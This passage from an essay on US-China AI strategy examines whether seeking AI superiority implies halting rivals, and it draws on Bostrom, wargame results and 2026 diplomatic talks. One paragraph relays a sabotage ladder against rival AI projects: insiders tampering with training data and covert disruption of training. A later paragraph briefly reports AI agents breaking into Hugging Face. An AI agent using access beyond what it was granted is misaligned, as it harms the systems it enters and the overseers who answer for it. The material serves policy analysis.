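Some proposals would let both sides continue. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want America to make its AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking it or by reaching AGI first. They draw on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead of the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could give competitors reason to cooperate on non-proliferation, though this would restrict third countries.

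In Fearon's theory, a rising state that fears a preventive attack may also prefer to limit its own new strength, as European powers once let their neighbours gain territory to match their own gains. China, for example, could accept a verified cap on its computing power in exchange for being left alone. A state that was extending its lead would need to give its rivals similar reassurance. The LessWrong post suggests lie detectors good enough to show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, or a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Nobody has either, and a rival would have to be sure that the leading state could not retrain the superintelligence later.

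### Where the argument holds

The four meanings of superiority differ most over whether a strong rival is acceptable and whether something milder than a halt would do.

| Premise | Technology and markets | Military advantage | Time to make AI safe | Power to set limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority must last | Only as a position to win again | For a monopoly, but not for deterrence | No | Usually |
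| The rival would catch up or become dangerous | It might catch up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The leader could not accept this | It could | It could not, if parity looks fatal | Depends on how careful the rival is | It could not |
| A halt has a bearable cost | Not needed | Superiority is supposed to supply the means | Doubtful with a short lead | Superiority is supposed to supply the means |
| Nothing milder would do | A better product would | Disputed | A verified joint slowdown would | Differs from one proposal to the next |

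Wanting America to have the most customers and the best models does not imply halting rival programs. A Chinese laboratory that keeps working is a nuisance to someone with that goal, and the remedy is to sell more. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence, and say that a state can pursue the first without the second.

Seeking superiority logically commits a state to halting rivals only if superiority is defined to include the halt, for example as a world in which no rival has frontier AI. "Unchallenged" dominance, taken literally, means this, but few people who use the word spell out such a goal.

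In the remaining cases the implication is strategic, meaning that it depends on what the leader believes about the world. Most people who expect superintelligence will agree that a rival six months behind would eventually build something dangerous. They disagree about whether the leader could live with that, and whether an agreement, a cap or a good defence would make it tolerable. The implication depends mostly on these two premises. The premise about the downsides of stopping a rival affects when a leader would act more than what it would want. Here the argument has an internal difficulty, because a leader only slightly ahead has the most to fear from being overtaken and is the least able to prevent it. A leader that is seven times as capable may have the means to stop its rival, but it may also be able to defend itself against whatever the rival builds.

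Neither a lead in AI nor defences would protect a state from some dangers, such as a foreign laboratory losing control of an AI that could kill everyone. People who fear this have the best reason to insist that rivals halt, however far ahead the leading state is. But the leader's own laboratories pose the same danger, unless they have learned how to keep control of such an AI and the rival's have not.

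## How present aims compare with the expected restraint

A leader that could halt a rival's program might choose not to. Bostrom gave five reasons why people might hold back: they value further gains less and less, they follow rules and habits, they can't be sure what would follow, they fear one another, and takeover is expensive. Officials and writers have now said enough about AI to show how much these reasons matter to them. But Bostrom was asking how a winner would act, and they are speaking before anyone has won.

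### Bostrom's five reasons today

Bostrom's first reason for expecting restraint, that each further gain is worth less than the last, applies well to people who measure success by market share. By Sacks's test, a country wins by holding most of the world market, and the rest would not be worth a war. Bessent, by contrast, warns of a Chinese victory in a contest where even a cautious government might gamble to avoid losing everything.

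Suppose two powers each hold 50 percent of what is at stake, and the leader values a share at its square root, so doubling its share is worth much less than twice as much to it. An all-or-nothing bid with an even chance of success is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, while leaving things alone is worth √50, or about 7.1, so the leader doesn't bid. Now suppose that a rival left alone has a chance *q* of later taking everything. Waiting is then worth only 7.1 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 5 once *q* exceeds about 29 percent. A leader that didn't mind risk would bid at any *q* above zero, so caution still restrains the leader, but only while the rival seems unlikely to win. Someone who believes Trump's claim that America is far ahead, and also that the loser loses everything, has reason to leave China alone for now and to reconsider if the gap closes.

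Bostrom's second reason covers people who settle for good enough, obey rules whatever the benefit, or act out a role. Bessent sounded like someone settling for good enough in November 2026, when he said that America did not want to cut its economy off from China's and that "we just need to de-risk" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026). Rules against interfering with foreign laboratories are harder to find. None of the American presidential documents since October 2024 rules out suppression. Amodei proposes rules for democracies, but they mostly concern what a government may do to its own citizens. A role can also push a leader towards suppression. Representative Mast cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain, and in those roles America would have a duty to act against China's laboratories.

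Researchers are often unsure what would follow a victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects of AGI and superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict, because nobody knows how the technology will develop or how societies will respond. Little of this doubt appears in official statements, and there is none in the claim that "whoever wins AI, wins". Shulman and Armstrong offered a reason to expect this. They thought that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, would be more likely to take the lead. If so, doubt could restrain most governments but have little effect on the one that wins.

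The fear of factions reappears in Katzke and Futerman's warning that whoever controls a superintelligence could stage a coup. Washington has dealt with a related worry by concentrating control. The June 2026 memorandum denies companies an off switch for the models that soldiers use. An army can reasonably want this, but it also removes one of the parties that could have refused. Government officials still disagree in ordinary ways. Bessent has differed openly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he now says that officials are "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

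The clearest reason for America's restraint is that going further would hurt America too. It has relied on withholding chips, which mainly loses it sales and which a president can reverse. China can also retaliate if America goes further. In November its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America was about to expire, and its Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures over the new rule on rented chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist, Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing would want to avoid reimposing its controls on rare earths because that would destroy the trade truce. Each government therefore has something to lose by escalating. But this restraint depends on the rival's ability to hurt the leader, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove that ability.

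The leader also has less drastic options than the war Bostrom had in mind. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state might escalate against a rival's AI project. It would begin with espionage. Insiders might then tamper with training data or the finished model, and hackers might covertly disrupt training so that the AI performed poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The state would then move to open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or nearby power plants, then to missiles, and finally to wider hostilities. The early steps kill nobody, are easy to deny, and are the least likely to become public, so the lack of public reports that America has sabotaged a Chinese training run is only weak evidence that it hasn't done so.

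### Fear of catastrophe as a reason to bind others

Shulman and Armstrong start with the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that humanity might be able to build superintelligence but choose not to, because of what he called "motivational defeaters". People might restrict, slow and manage the work to reduce the danger. Fear would then restrain whoever was ahead, whereas many of today's authors, including O'Keefe and Tegmark, use the same fear to argue for restraining others. *Superintelligence Strategy* says some leaders might justify missile strikes on datacentres by arguing that it would be worse to let one actor risk "dominating or destroying the world".

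Fear of an accident doesn't by itself explain why anyone would stop only the rival. If two projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 percent. Stopping the rival's project would reduce that to 10 percent, and stopping both would reduce it to zero. Someone who wants to stop only the rival must have a further reason, such as believing their own side is much more careful, wanting the benefits of AI, or distrusting what the rival would do with it.

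The proposals differ in how far they would restrain America. Yudkowsky and Tegmark would stop American and Chinese laboratories alike, so in their plans fear restrains the leader as well as everyone else. Amodei would restrain both sides, but China more. Aschenbrenner's deal comes closest to fully reversing the expected restraint, because it would limit China permanently and let America decide how cautious to be. The American government has hardly taken part in this reversal. Trump dismisses the fear itself, and his officials mostly justify holding China back by citing the danger of losing to it.

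The reversal weakens the inference from human caution to human restraint, because a more frightened leader may see more reason to act. It doesn't contradict Bostrom, who left fear of an accident off his list, and Shulman and Armstrong had anticipated it before his book came out.

### Before a victory and after one

A promise of restraint made today is weak evidence, because nobody has to keep it yet. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is an even chance that American leaders would hold back after winning. Suppose also that 90 percent of leaders who would hold back promise to do so, and 80 percent of leaders who would not hold back make the same promise. Hearing the promise should raise the official's confidence only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose the promise had to come with a concession, such as the Chinese-held kill switches that Kokotajlo's plan allows for. If 90 percent of the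 sincere leaders but only 20 percent of the insincere ones would accept that, his confidence would rise to 82 percent.

No American president has promised to leave Chinese laboratories alone, which is a little surprising given how easy that promise would be to make. Presidents may not want to give up a threat that might be useful in negotiations, or to look weak at home. Aggressive talk is easy too, and a politician can demand unchallenged dominance to win an argument about datacentres without having thought about what he would do with it.

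The circumstances that hold leaders back now may also disappear once one of them wins. A reader in Grace's reading group suggested the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Cortés, and later Pizarro, each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Other readers objected that disease and many local rebels helped the Spaniards, so technology contributed less to their advantage than it seems. The conquests are still useful evidence about motives to set against 1945–49, because the conquerors had little to lose at home and much to gain, and most of the harm fell on other people.

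The people who write most about restraint would probably not make the decision either. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call to slow down, and that Trump refused. He compares this disagreement between a fearful industry and governments that do not share its fear to the one between Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and President Truman, who decided how to use it. Altman replied to Trump that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Bostrom's list does not include fame as a peacemaker, though this might influence some presidents more than anything he lists.

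### What players do in a simulated race

Games offer a different kind of evidence because players have to act rather than just describe what they would do. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years, in which a team takes two actions and divides its research effort, either of which it can keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The race is to "radically transformative AI", the most advanced kind in the game and roughly what others call AGI.

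Most games had 8 to 12 players, including university students, think-tank staff, insurers and employees of AI companies. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in America, so the people playing China were mostly Westerners, many of whom were less comfortable in that role.

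In the published account, the attacker is most often the losing side, as Fearon's theory would predict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked to stop the frontrunner from reaching the most advanced AI. In their example, China and Tencent hack Alphabet to halt its research or steal the results. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, which set Western companies back. A few games ended in nuclear war or included the use of nuclear weapons.

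Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how often a leader tried to halt a rival. In one of their examples, the American government and Microsoft hack a secret Tencent project, but it is unclear who was ahead. Players occasionally gained such superiority in cyber power that the game ended before anyone had built the most advanced AI.

The games are more informative about whether fear of an accident restrains a leader. In almost all of them, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many of these players knew a good deal about the dangers and had spent the game warning others about them. Some games included an earlier pause, before anyone was close to AGI, and those games often turned out better. In the few games where the powers agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least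 one team usually cheated.

These results have several weaknesses. The three facilitators who reported them had also designed the game and decided the outcome of players' actions. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Players lose nothing when an imaginary city is destroyed, and the rules count accumulated power towards victory, which may explain some of the aggression. A game like this can show which moves occur to well-informed people under pressure, but not how often real governments would make them.

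The game also stops just before the situation Bostrom asked about. Once a team deploys its AI, the players roll dice to see whether it is safe and the facilitator narrates the rest, so no player has to decide, as a president who has won safely, what to do about the loser's laboratories.

The facilitators came to think that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical, because without one the runner-up sees the leader's AI as a threat to its existence and feels justified in attacking. Though committed to Western values, they also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under such an agreement. They admit they don't know how to stop a winner from breaking it. In their example, China promises that after it wins, it will let Western countries develop their own advanced AI. To make this promise credible, each side would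 have to build safeguards into its systems and let the other inspect its most sensitive military technology, which no two rivals have ever done.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have started talking about AI, though not yet about promises like these. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

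The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings about AI incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without instructions, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model and a market crash might both qualify, but very different people would need to handle them.

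Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the US and China should have no illusions about their differences on AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists what he wanted from the talks: fewer misunderstandings, shared methods for testing advanced models, human judgement in control, and direct warnings of serious incidents. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to the more general Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

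The agreement is a sign of restraint, because both governments would give up some speed in war to reduce the chance of a disaster. But it limits only how they use AI in war, so they remain free to stop each other from building it. A general could personally order a missile strike on a Chinese datacentre without violating the agreement as Bessent described it. The agreement also leaves "major" undefined, and none of the reports mentions inspections.

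The United States has kept trying to slow China down alongside the talks. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the summit, and in the interview about the agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between competing and keeping humans in charge of weapons. A government can indeed do both, so we can learn little from the talks about what it would do with an overwhelming lead. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the discussions, which fits Amodei's hope that a lead makes agreement easier. But Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

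The expected restraint also depends heavily on the two presidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor would inherit whatever lead America had by then without having given Xi that assurance.
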